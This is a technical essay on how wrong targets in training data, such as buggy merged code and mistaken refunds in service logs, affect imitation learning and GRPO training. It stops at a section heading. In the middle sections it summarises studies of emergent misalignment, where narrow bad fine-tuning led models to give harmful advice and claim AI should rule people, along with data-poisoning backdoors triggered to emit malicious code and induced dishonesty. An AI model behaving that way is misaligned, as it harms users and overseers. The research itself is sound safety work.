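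The largest version of Codex, an OpenAI model for code, reproduced the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times. Its other continuations matched neither, and most of those the researchers read were wrong in some other way. All the bugs had been fixed by February 2019, before OpenAI collected Codex's training data, so the corrected code was also publicly available.

Earlier code can lead a model to produce the bug, for example if it defines a variable that only the faulty version uses. Jesse and colleagues therefore dropped every case in which the programmer had changed anything besides the faulty statement, so that the code before the statement was the same for the bug and the fix.

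Even with this control, the code before each statement may mislead a model that has never seen the bug, because the collection contains only statements that a programmer once got wrong. Later results suggest that this explains part of the effect. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested seven models on 546 lines with a known bug and 546 correct lines of similar structure from the same projects. GPT-4 reproduced the correct version of 12% of the bug-prone lines and 30% of the ordinary ones. On the bug-prone lines, the seven models together produced about as many completions close to the bug as close to the fix. About 40% of the buggy completions were exact copies of the historical bug.

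Guo and colleagues then tried newer bugs, from October 2021 to September 2023, which were less likely to be in the training data. The results for GPT-4o are the most informative:

| GPT-4o's completions | Older bugs | Newer bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the fix or closer to it | 177 of 546 (32%) | 542 of 1,899 (29%) |
| Same as the bug or closer to it | 184 of 546 (34%) | 567 of 1,899 (30%) |
| Exact copies among the buggy completions | 152 of 184 (83%) | 117 of 567 (21%) |

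The model made mistakes nearly as often on newer bugs as on older ones, but it copied the historical mistake word for word much less often. Memorised code plausibly explains the difference, but the two collections also contain different kinds of programs, so age may not be the only cause.

In the newest of these studies, *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) checked whether the 16,899 Java bugs and their fixes had been in the training data. They tested models trained largely on The Stack v2, a public collection of code that they could search. In that collection, they found only the bug in 7% of cases, only the fix in 14%, both in 13% and neither in 67%. For each case, they generated five continuations and looked for exact matches.

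The models reproduced bugs more often than fixes in all four groups, even where neither version was in the training data, so they could make a particular mistake without having seen it. But they reproduced bugs most often where only the bug was in the data. Having seen only the fix helped the StarCoder2 models slightly and another model, SmolLM3, hardly at all.

Exposure had a similar effect on the probabilities that the models assigned to the two versions. Perplexity, a common measure, is lower when text is more predictable to the model. For the mid-sized StarCoder2 model, the fix had lower perplexity than the bug in 62% of cases where only the fix had been in the data, 57% where neither had, and 44% where only the bug had.

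Besides exposure, these groups differ in how long the bugs lasted. Bugs that appeared in the data without their fixes had lasted through about 14,000 commits (recorded changes to the project) on average, compared with about 6,000 for all bugs. They may have lasted so long because they looked right, which would also make a model more likely to write them. Similarly, Jesse and colleagues had found that the bugs Codex reproduced had taken programmers longer to fix than the ones it avoided.

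Experiments that deliberately change the training data avoid this problem. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of research on flaws in generated code, describes one in which researchers added malicious hardware designs with a hidden trigger to the training data. The trained model then produced the malicious code whenever the trigger appeared. The review distinguishes this causal evidence from audits, which can show only that a flaw was in the data and that models produce similar flaws.

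*SoK* (2025), a work on the security of AI coding tools, tested whether models pick up security holes from examples in the prompt and found that they did not. It concludes that the holes in their code come from entrenched habits, which would need further training to correct. A correct example in the prompt might likewise do little to change a learned habit of paying late refunds in an agent trained on the clerk's logs.

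### Adding a second opinion to noisy labels

If an agent takes whichever action is most likely, a developer can correct the agent without correcting every record, by making the right action more likely than the recorded mistake. *ASSIST* (Ye, Feng and Yilmaz, 2022) did this for MultiWOZ, whose training conversations still contained many wrong dialogue states after several rounds of correction.

They first trained an auxiliary model on a small set of clean conversations. It then predicted a state for every turn in the large, noisy training set. For each item in the state, such as the area of a restaurant, the main model learned from a mixture of the two labels. As *MetaASSIST* (2022), a follow-up, explains, the mixture is a weighted sum, which can be written as

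combined label = α · predicted label + (1 − α) · recorded label

with α between 0 and 1. Suppose the recorded area is "north", the customer asked for "centre", the auxiliary model predicts "centre", and α is 0.6. A main model that fits the mixture gives "centre" a probability of 60%, so its likeliest answer is right even though the record is still wrong.

This raised the share of turns with a completely correct state by up to 28.16% on MultiWOZ 2.0 and 8.41% on the more thoroughly corrected version 2.4, compared with training on the recorded labels alone. The gain on version 2.4 was probably smaller because its training labels had already received corrections.

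The method works only to the extent that the auxiliary model's errors differ from the annotators'. For a shop, the clean set would have to include late refund requests that somebody had checked against the 30-day rule. An auxiliary model trained on ordinary logs would learn the clerks' habits and so confirm their mistakes.

### Coding agents trained on unverified work

Training on wrong records doesn't always make a model worse. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) at the Allen Institute for AI trained coding agents on work that nobody had tested, and selecting that work strictly brought no clear benefit.

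Their method has a stronger "teacher" model do each task twice. In the first run, the teacher starts from a randomly chosen function and a vague complaint, such as a problem with code clarity, and changes the code. It then writes a description of that change. In the second run, it receives only the description and tries to make the same change again. If P₁ and P₂ are the sets of lines changed in the two runs, the score is

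r = |P₁ ∩ P₂| / |P₁|

the share of the first run's changes that the second run repeated. A developer can keep only the runs above some threshold of r and fine-tune a smaller model on them.

Shen and colleagues compared thresholds of 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1, training on up to 7,400 runs and repeating each experiment three times. Average results on SWE-bench Verified differed by at most 2.9 percentage points, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.066). Runs from the first stage, which had no earlier patch to match, worked about as well. Shen and colleagues trained their final model on runs without any threshold on r, and it solved 49.5% of the benchmark's problems.

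The p-value alone is weak evidence that the thresholds are equivalent, because twelve results are too few to detect a modest difference. The lack of steady improvement at stricter thresholds is more persuasive, as is a comparison with SWE-smith, an earlier method that checks its training runs with tests. With the same teacher and number of runs, the student trained on SERA's untested data solved 30.0% of the problems, while the one trained on SWE-smith's data solved 25.3%, though the two methods also used different tasks.

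However, r measures agreement rather than correctness. The reference patch comes from the same teacher and may also be wrong. If the teacher misunderstands the code in the same way twice, r is 1. A low score may mean only that the second run solved the problem differently. A threshold of 0 excludes nothing, so that set presumably contained many good runs too. The experiment therefore shows that training can tolerate disagreement between two attempts by a competent model, but not what share of wrong patches it can tolerate.

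Shen and colleagues suggest that a failed run still demonstrates useful skills, such as finding the relevant file and turning a request into an edit. Imitation trains the student on every step. If the only mistake in a failed run of 40 actions is in the final edit, the other 39 are still good examples. In another experiment that fits this explanation, they removed the teacher's written reasoning and kept only its tool calls. The student's success rate fell from 41% to 23%, a far larger effect than any threshold had.

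The similarity between the training text and the model's own writing may also matter. *Shape of Thought* (2025), which Shen and colleagues cite, found that models can learn from worked solutions with wrong final answers. Human-written solutions became better training material after a language model paraphrased them, and the originals were harder for the model to predict than some entirely flawed synthetic solutions. A language model wrote SERA's runs, but a clerk's log wouldn't have that advantage.

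Unlike these coding runs, a late refund may take only three steps: the clerk looks up the order, issues the refund and tells the customer. The wrong step, issuing the refund, is the decision the agent most needs to learn, and the other two teach it little that it can't already do. The clerk's mistake also recurs in the same situation, while coding mistakes vary from one program to the next. And a model can improve on SWE-bench while learning to break a rule that the benchmark's tests don't cover.

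Shen and colleagues tested one family of student models on one benchmark, and they warn that correct code may become necessary once a model has learned the basic skills. Their model also copied an irrelevant habit. The runs it had learned from ended with a call to a "submit" tool, so it tried to call that tool after finishing its edits in Claude Code, where the tool didn't exist.

### Whether wrong answers affect unrelated tasks

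Fine-tuning a model on wrong answers to one narrow task can also make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) recounts the best-known case, in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI models to write insecure code without warning the user. On unrelated questions, the models then gave unsafe advice and argued that AI should rule over people.

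*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes training GPT-4o on advice in several subjects that was correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. Both kinds of wrong advice produced broad misalignment, and the subtly wrong advice produced slightly more on average.

In a log, however, most outcomes are right, so the share of wrong data matters. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in which 10% to 90% of the answers were wrong. They tested the models on questions from the same subject and on general questions that reveal harmful attitudes, and a language model graded their answers.

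| Share of wrong examples | Code: poor or dangerous answers | Obviously wrong financial advice: harmful answers to general questions | Subtly wrong financial advice: harmful answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 9.5% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 49% | 22.5% | 38.9% |

The wrong code produced no harmful answers to general questions at any share. (The published table for health advice repeats the finance figures exactly, so it can't serve as separate evidence.)

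These figures don't support Ouyang and colleagues' conclusion that even 10% of wrong data causes a dramatic decline. When 10% of the code in the training data was wrong, 3% of the answers were poor or dangerous, compared with 4% for GPT-4o before fine-tuning. The share of financial answers graded "excellent" did fall, from 89% to 16%. But no model was fine-tuned on entirely correct data, so the drop may come from the style of the training answers rather than from their errors.

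Other experiments found effects at much lower shares of bad data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) mixed insecure code with harmless conversations on other subjects and reports that, when the test prompt resembled the coding data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. The harmless data hid the misalignment on ordinary test questions but barely reduced it on prompts that resembled the bad examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also found that adding unrelated conversations did not eliminate misalignment, and that the subject of the bad advice affected it much more than the added conversations did.

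The contrast with Ouyang's results makes sense if a model learns a separate rate for each context, as it did for the customers who pleaded. Ouyang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers within the same subject, so a higher share of right answers made the right answer more likely in that subject. In *Conditional misalignment*, all the code was insecure, whatever share of the training set it made up. Similarly, a shop that adds thousands of correct address changes to its training data would do little to correct what the agent has learned about late refunds.

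Dishonesty seems to be even more sensitive to bad data. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that misaligned examples increased dishonesty even when they made up only 1% of the data for an ordinary task. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports similar results when 1% to 5% of the data contained either severe errors or plausible inaccuracies, and describes reducing the share of bad data as necessary but only a partial remedy. These experiments measured lying and deception, so their results don't contradict the zeros in Ouyang's table.

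*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that most studies in this area rely on a small set of questions, and that the results depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off scores. Some tests also confuse misalignment with lost ability, since a model that has become worse at answering may give dangerous advice without any broader change in behaviour. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and found that models with similar overall rates behaved quite differently.

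The evidence that misalignment is easy to undo is also uncertain. The OpenAI work reports that 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly trained models towards and away from bad behaviour. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

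### Scattered mistakes and deliberately wrong data

The researchers in these experiments mostly wrote or selected bad answers on purpose. The bad examples in such a set all have a similar effect, such as harming a user who has asked for help, so one general change in the model, towards giving harmful advice, would account for all of them. A clerk who occasionally misreads a date doesn't create this pattern, because the other logs show the clerk following the rules in nearly identical cases, and the wrong refund doesn't harm the customer who asked for it.

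The closest evidence on ordinary human mistakes comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which also covers fine-tuning on natural data produced by people. This fine-tuning caused broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. However, the data did not come from customer service, and none of these experiments used logs with a known share of wrong outcomes. Broad misalignment from scattered clerical errors is therefore possible but unlikely. The more immediate concern is that the agent learns to pay late refunds.

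Logs can also contain systematic errors. Clerks who earn a bonus for satisfied customers may regularly promise refunds that the shop will never pay, and a filter for satisfied customers would keep many of those conversations. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* includes a similar experiment, in which assistants trained themselves on simulated conversations and the users' feedback. The assistants became significantly less honest when only 10% of the users were biased, although nobody had put deliberately wrong answers into the data.

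## What reinforcement learning does with a wrong final state

Imitation teaches a model to issue the late refund as the clerk did, even if the model would never have issued it on its own. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1, a wrong gold outcome can change the model's behaviour only if some of the model's own attempts reach that outcome.

### Comparing attempts within a group

The usual training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. A program samples a group of attempts from the current model, often 8 or 16, and gives each one a reward r of 1 if its final state matches the gold outcome and 0 otherwise. The advantage of attempt i, as Gupta and Joshi write it, is

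A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. (Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) This is Brown's A = R − b with the group average as the baseline, divided by the spread of the rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If m of G attempts match the gold outcome, the formula reduces to

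+√((G − m)/m) for each match, and −√(m/(G − m)) for each of the others.

If the gold outcome is the late headphones refund and the agent refuses it in all eight attempts, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0. The agent learns nothing from the eight conversations, but the wrong target does no harm. Some versions of the method, such as DAPO, discard groups like this. The rewards are also equal if the agent pays the refund in all eight attempts, so an agent that already makes the clerk's mistake every time is not corrected.

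Now suppose the agent pays in 5% of its attempts. A group of eight contains at least one refund with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If only one attempt pays, it gets an advantage of +2.65, and each of the seven correct refusals gets −0.38. The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so training also discourages the steps that led to each refusal, such as looking up the delivery date. If half the group had paid, each refund would have received only +1. Larger advantages for rare successes help a model learn difficult tasks, but they also reinforce a rare mistake more strongly when it matches a wrong target.

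A low error rate offers less protection than the 34% suggests, because training often repeats the same tasks several times. If the agent's behaviour stayed the same over ten passes, the probability that at least one group would contain a refund would be 98%. Larger groups are also more likely to contain one. With 16 attempts, the probability in a single pass is 56%, and a lone refund gets an advantage of +3.87. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, lowers the advantage of a lone refund among eight attempts to +0.875, which is still positive.

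An ambiguous target works the same way. In the earlier example, either a card refund or store credit would do, but the log contains a card refund. If the agent gives store credit in six of eight attempts, each card refund gets +1.73 and each store credit −0.58. With enough training, the agent will always refund the card. This does less harm than a late refund, and the agent might have settled on one option anyway. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds in a mathematical analysis that GRPO tends to concentrate on whichever correct answer was most likely at the start, even when all earn the reward. When only the stored outcome is rewarded, it determines which option the agent settles on.

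### Fresh errors and fixed errors

A checking program can make errors that vary from one attempt to the next, for example because it sometimes times out. A wrong gold outcome gives the wrong reward every time the agent attempts the task. Most theory about noisy rewards concerns errors that vary between attempts.

Rad and colleagues derived the condition under which an agent still learns from a checker that makes fresh errors. Let p be the probability that the agent acts wrongly on a task. A correct attempt earns the reward with probability TPR, the true-positive rate, and a wrong attempt earns it with probability FPR, the false-positive rate. The average reward is (1 − p)·TPR + p·FPR. Subtracting this average and dividing by the standard deviation σ gives the expected advantages:

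- correct attempt: p·J/σ
- wrong attempt: −(1 − p)·J/σ

where J = TPR − FPR. The gap between them is J/σ. Over many small updates with learning rate η, the probability of acting wrongly changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p(1 − p) comes from the effect of an update on the log-odds of acting wrongly, and the other from converting log-odds back into a probability. Since every factor except J is positive, the agent improves if TPR exceeds FPR, stays the same if they are equal, and gets worse if FPR is higher. If p is 0 or 1, the agent doesn't change, because all its attempts are alike.

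In this theory, fresh errors slow learning without changing where it ends, as long as J is positive. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems, with groups of eight attempts per problem. They flipped the checker's verdicts at random, with a new draw for each attempt, and ran every setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

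| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction clearly changes at J = 0, but the experiment lasted only two passes through the data, too few to confirm that the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

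For the task with the late refund, every refund earns the reward and no refusal does, so TPR is 0, FPR is 1 and J is −1, the worst possible value. On this task alone, the equation predicts that an agent that sometimes pays the refund will end up always paying it.

An average over tasks hides this. In the earlier example of three checks, 4.1% of the gold outcomes were still wrong. If correct and incorrect attempts are spread evenly over the tasks, the average TPR is 95.9% and the average FPR is at most 4.1%. The average J is therefore at least 0.92, which looks excellent, but no task has a J of 0.92. J is 1 on the sound tasks and −1 on tasks like the late refund.

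Adding more checkers doesn't help if they all use the same gold outcome. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) similarly reports that the errors of ordinary checkers tend to occur together within a group of attempts. A majority vote among several checkers doesn't remove this dependence, which may arise partly because some tasks are harder than others. When the gold outcome is wrong, the dependence is complete because every attempt in the group is compared with the same wrong outcome.

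### Fixed errors in real tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured the effect of fixed errors in MBPP, a collection of programming tasks that developers use for training. Each task has about three tests, and some of these tests accept the same wrong program every time. Zhang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks, five times with the original tests and five times with a stricter set of about 105 tests per task.

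Reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests, but on new tasks the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points, and a difference above 0.75 points is unlikely. The untrained model already produced most of the wrong programs that earned rewards, and such programs did not become more common during training.

The errors were concentrated in a few tasks. Before training, Zhang had flagged the tasks whose original tests accepted programs that the stricter tests rejected. During training, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on those tasks failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the others. In about 12% of the groups with at least one rewarded program, every rewarded program failed the stricter tests, so the whole positive advantage went to suspect code. (Only about half of these programs were definitely wrong. Others failed because of faults in the stricter tests or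 time limits.)

The small loss on new tasks suggests that lenient tests do little harm, at least for small models and 400 training steps, but it is weaker evidence that wrong gold outcomes do little harm. A lenient test still rewards correct programs, so TPR stays high and J seldom falls below zero. But when the gold outcome is a late refund, every correct refusal scores 0.

The direction of the errors may matter as well as their number. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to a checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the checker accepted answers within a margin on either side of the correct one, the models improved but levelled off too early. When it accepted wrong answers on only one side, its error rate was lower at the start, but the models ended up worse, probably because the reward steadily pushed them towards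 answers on that side.

Arithmetic problems are very different from refunds, but the errors in service logs are probably one-sided too, in the customer's favour, like the forbidden certificates in tau-bench.

### Tasks with conflicting targets

Rad and colleagues analyse one task at a time, whereas a shop's log contains many requests for late refunds, and most of them may have the right target. Suppose a share w of these tasks have a refund as the gold outcome and the others a refusal, and nothing in the messages, records or rules tells them apart. The agent then pays with the same probability π in all of them, and its expected reward is

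w·π + (1 − w)·(1 − π) = (1 − w) + (2w − 1)·π

The reward is highest when the agent never pays if w is less than one half, and when it always pays if w is more than one half. The advantages push the agent in the same direction. Changing the target from a refund to a refusal swaps the 1s and 0s in a group, which reverses the sign of every advantage. The wrong tasks therefore cancel an equal number of right ones, and the agent learns from the rest.

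With 20% wrong targets, the agent still learns to refuse, though the push towards refusal is only 60% as strong as with clean targets. Fixed errors here act like fresh ones with J = 0.6. Imitation would produce an agent that pays 20% of the time at a temperature of 1. Reinforcement learning is therefore better than imitation at removing scattered mistakes, but worse when the clerks were wrong more often than right. If they wrongly paid 60% of late requests, imitation gives an agent that pays 60% of the time, while reinforcement learning gives one that always pays.

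When the agent can tell the faulty cases apart, it learns to do what the clerks did most often in each kind of case. In the earlier example, clerks wrongly paid 60% of the customers who pleaded and 10% of the others. J is 0.6 over all late requests but −0.2 for customers who plead. With enough training, an agent would pay everyone who pleads and nobody else. Its probabilities would then be close to 0 or 1, so one could no longer tell from its behaviour that the clerks had been divided.

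A model might even recognise individual tasks by a name or an order number and, over several training passes, learn each wrong refund separately. This might do little harm to new customers, whose names and order numbers are different. Real agents probably fall somewhere between treating all late requests alike and memorising each one, depending on the model, the number of passes and how much the faulty cases have in common.

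### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Several experiments seem to show that wrong answers hardly matter. In the best-known one, *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with five different rewards and tested it on the MATH-500 benchmark. To reward wrong answers, they labelled each problem with the model's own most common answer, kept the problems for which that answer was wrong, and rewarded only attempts that reproduced it.

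| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a random half of attempts) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. Shao and colleagues found that the improvement came partly from the model's tendency to write Python code while reasoning, which it often does even though it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they did not. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to more than 90%, even with spurious rewards. Llama and OLMo models, which had other tendencies, mostly gained little from these rewards or got worse.

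Researchers still disagree about why a random reward would strengthen a habit. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a limit on how far one update can move the model, which can favour behaviour that is already common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect to contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. As evidence of contamination, Gupta and Joshi cite the finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each problem, could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while a Llama model could reconstruct only 3.8%.

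The results on newer problems fit the contamination account. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct answer changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The large gains on MATH-500 are therefore weak evidence about whether a model can learn a task from wrong answers. Likewise, a higher benchmark score after training on logs is not evidence that the gold outcomes were right.

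### Truly wrong answers

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the answers that Shao and colleagues had used as wrong answers. Of 20 randomly chosen examples, 8 were in fact correct. Some had been labelled wrong because the data listed only one of several valid answers, and others because the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in another form. Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro, a checking program, a second model as judge and manual inspection to filter the data. They removed 16.4% of the examples, leaving 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

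They trained the same model on these problems in groups of 16. Its accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. The average drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

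The two sets of results are closer than Zhu and Kang suggest when they call the earlier findings invalid. Shao and colleagues also found that training on wrong answers gave worse results than training on correct ones, by 5 points, and removing the accidental correct answers widened the gap. They emphasised the gain over the untrained model, while Zhu and Kang emphasised the loss compared with clean data. Even in Zhu and Kang's experiment, the model trained entirely on wrong answers did slightly better than the untrained one with a single attempt per problem. It did up to 6.1 points worse with several attempts, so training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

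The wrong answers came from the same model that trained on them, so it could easily reproduce them. During training, the model earned rewards 149% higher on the wrong answers than on the correct ones. Similarly, if an agent tends to misread dates as the clerk did, its reward climbs quickly because it already makes the recorded mistake, and a developer who watches only the reward may think training is going well.

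Training with random numbers as answers left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained accuracy. This is more harm than expected, because a model seldom produces the random number and learns nothing when every answer in a group gets the same reward. One possible reason is that a rare match gets a large advantage. In a group of 16, a single match gets +3.87, while any correct answers get a negative advantage. Wrong targets that an agent rarely reaches may therefore still do damage if there are enough of them.

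### Human errors in database queries

Zhu and Kang's second experiment is the closest available test of training on original and corrected human answers. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, the text-to-SQL benchmark with many known annotation errors. One researcher proposed corrections and another checked them, and together they corrected 372 examples (62%). They trained five models (32 billion to 685 billion parameters) on the original and the corrected version. Each model could run a query, look at the result and revise the query over several turns. It earned a reward of 1 if its final query returned the same result as the expert's.

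Training on the original examples gave accuracies 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than training on the corrected ones. Zhu and Kang tested on Arcwise's corrected version of BIRD's Mini-Dev set to avoid rewarding the same mistakes again.

The loss was consistent but small for a set in which most examples had errors. Some of the original queries probably returned the right result despite a mistake, and the mistakes differed from one question to the next, so the models may have learned more from the sound parts than from the errors. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of wrong queries from that of ambiguous questions. A text-to-SQL model only reads a database, whereas a service agent changes one. Average accuracy also would not show whether a model had learned one particular forbidden action.

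### Why the experiments disagree

The studies with more optimistic results mostly use errors that change during training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems and corrupted the rewards of whole groups at random. Error rates of up to 20% changed the average reward in late tests by less than 1 point, and a rate of 30% changed it by about 2 points, though larger losses are within the margin of error. The corruption was redrawn during training, so a task with the wrong reward on one pass would usually have the right one on the next. A wrong gold outcome is like a corrupted group that stays corrupted on every pass. The paper doesn't claim that training can withstand persistent errors.

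Fresh errors can also be harmful. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final score only from 75.85% to 72.02%, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped. In another, flipping the rewards for 10% of individual attempts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, more than flipping the same share of whole groups. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so the tolerance for errors found in these studies may be partly specific to Qwen.

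Researchers have also proposed adjusting the reward or the update for a known error rate, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). Such a correction did not consistently help on the faulty BIRD examples, where the errors depend on the question.

### Agents trained on final states

Developers already train agents with rewards based on the final database state. *LOGIGEN* generated 20,000 tasks in eight domains for this kind of training. Imitation training followed by reinforcement learning raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on tau2-bench from 40.7% to 79.5%. The system builds domain rules into the database, which rejects forbidden changes. If the 30-day limit were translated correctly into the database, no generated target could contain a late refund.

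In *EnterpriseGym CORECRAFT*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work for a simulated seller of computer parts, with 16 attempts per task. Experts wrote criteria for each task, and a language model judged each attempt against them. The reward was the share of criteria met, not a comparison of final states. After one pass through the training data, success on new tasks rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and the agent's score on tau2-bench's retail tasks rose by 7.4 points.

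Dividing by the standard deviation can undo the protection that partial credit gives against a wrong criterion. Suppose there are ten criteria, each worth a tenth of the reward. All eight attempts in a group meet nine of them, and one attempt also meets the tenth, which mistakenly requires a late refund. That attempt gets a reward of 1.0 and the others get 0.9. The advantages are +2.65 and −0.38, the same as with rewards of 1 and 0.

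Neither project tested what happens when some targets are wrong. Gupta and Joshi, whose survey covers work up to September 2026, found no training studies of errors in checking agents' work. No published study appears to have trained the same agent on tau-bench's original and corrected gold outcomes, or on service logs with a known share of wrong final states. The effect on such agents therefore has to be predicted from the advantage formula and from experiments in mathematics and programming.

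A fairly simple test would be to train copies of one model on both versions of the airline tasks, then count forbidden certificates and cancellations in new conversations. Overall success would be a poor measure because gains elsewhere could hide a few extra forbidden refunds. There are only 50 airline tasks, so the test would also need many similar ones to show whether the model had learned to break a rule or had only memorised specific violations.

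### SWE-RL: rewarding resemblance to merged code

SWE-RL, which Wei, Duchenne and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses reinforcement learning to train a model directly on past outcomes from open-source software. Each merged patch records how programmers resolved a problem. The model proposes its own patch, and the reward depends on how similar that patch is to the merged one. Egashira and colleagues cite SWE-RL as an example of extending reinforcement learning to similarity-based rewards for code. The method doesn't require running tests, so it suits the many projects whose old versions are hard to run.

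Similarity to the merged patch is a matter of degree, so the attempts in a group seldom all get the same reward. The model therefore learns to write whatever most resembles the patch, even when no attempt reproduces it. If the problem has several good solutions, the model loses reward for choosing a different one. The merged patch may also contain a bug, and training then rewards the model for reproducing it.

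The other attempts in the group affect how strongly the model learns the bug. Suppose similarity runs from 0 to 1, and the group has four attempts. One copies the merged patch, including its bug, and scores 1.00. Another fixes the bug but is otherwise identical, and scores 0.98. The other two solve the problem correctly in a different way and score 0.40 each. The advantages are +1.03, +0.97, −1.00 and −1.00. The buggy and fixed patches get nearly the same advantage, so the model mainly learns to prefer the original design.

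Later in training, all four attempts may use that design. If only one contains the bug, it scores 1.00 and the other three score 0.98 each. The spread is now tiny, so dividing by it magnifies the difference. The buggy patch gets +1.73 and each correct one gets −0.58. With this formula, a model that has learned to write patches like the original programmers' would then start to learn their mistakes and arbitrary details of their style.

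## How to clean logged outcomes before training

If a developer stores a late refund as a gold outcome, both imitation and reinforcement learning will teach the agent to repeat it, so the developer needs to find it before training. A practical approach is to first estimate the error rate from a random sample, then search the whole set for suspected errors, decide what to do with each one, and finally draw a fresh random sample.

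### Estimating the error rate

If reviewers read 100 randomly chosen outcomes and find no errors, up to about 3% of the training targets could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. If the true error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when e is 2.95%. For n outcomes without an error, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 error-free outcomes.

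Rare kinds of request need their own samples. If late refund requests make up 2% of a log, a random sample of 300 outcomes will include about six of them. Even if all six are right, as many as 39% of the outcomes for late refund requests could be wrong. A developer can instead sample each kind of request separately, then multiply each kind's error rate by its share of the log and add the results to estimate the overall error rate.

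In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) checked 200 random questions from the text-to-SQL benchmark BIRD and found faults in 68 (34%), which puts the rate for the whole set between about 27% and 41%. BIRD's maintainers released a corrected version in November 2025, after a review by doctoral students and engineers, but 47 of the 68 faulty items had not changed. Checking a second sample after cleaning would have shown that many faults remained.

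Checking only the outcomes that look wrong can't replace checking the random sample. Zhang (2026) corrected 106 of 1,082 items in a benchmark of questions about long documents in *MMLongBench-Doc-V2*. The corrections came from questions that one system had answered confidently but that were marked wrong, so the overall error rate remains unmeasured, as Zhang acknowledges.

If reviewers have also labelled a random sample, a developer can turn the flagged share into an overall rate. Let d be the share of all items that the search flags, TPR the share of faulty items it flags, and FPR the share of sound items it flags. Then

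e = (d − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The search by Zhou and colleagues flagged 37.2% of the questions in the corrected version of BIRD. Using the labelled sample's TPR of 0.86 and FPR of 0.09, e is about 37% (range 30% to 43%). That range is hardly narrower than the one from the 200 labelled questions alone, because TPR and FPR come from the same 200 questions. The search is mainly useful for finding individual errors.

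### Strong models that agree against the record

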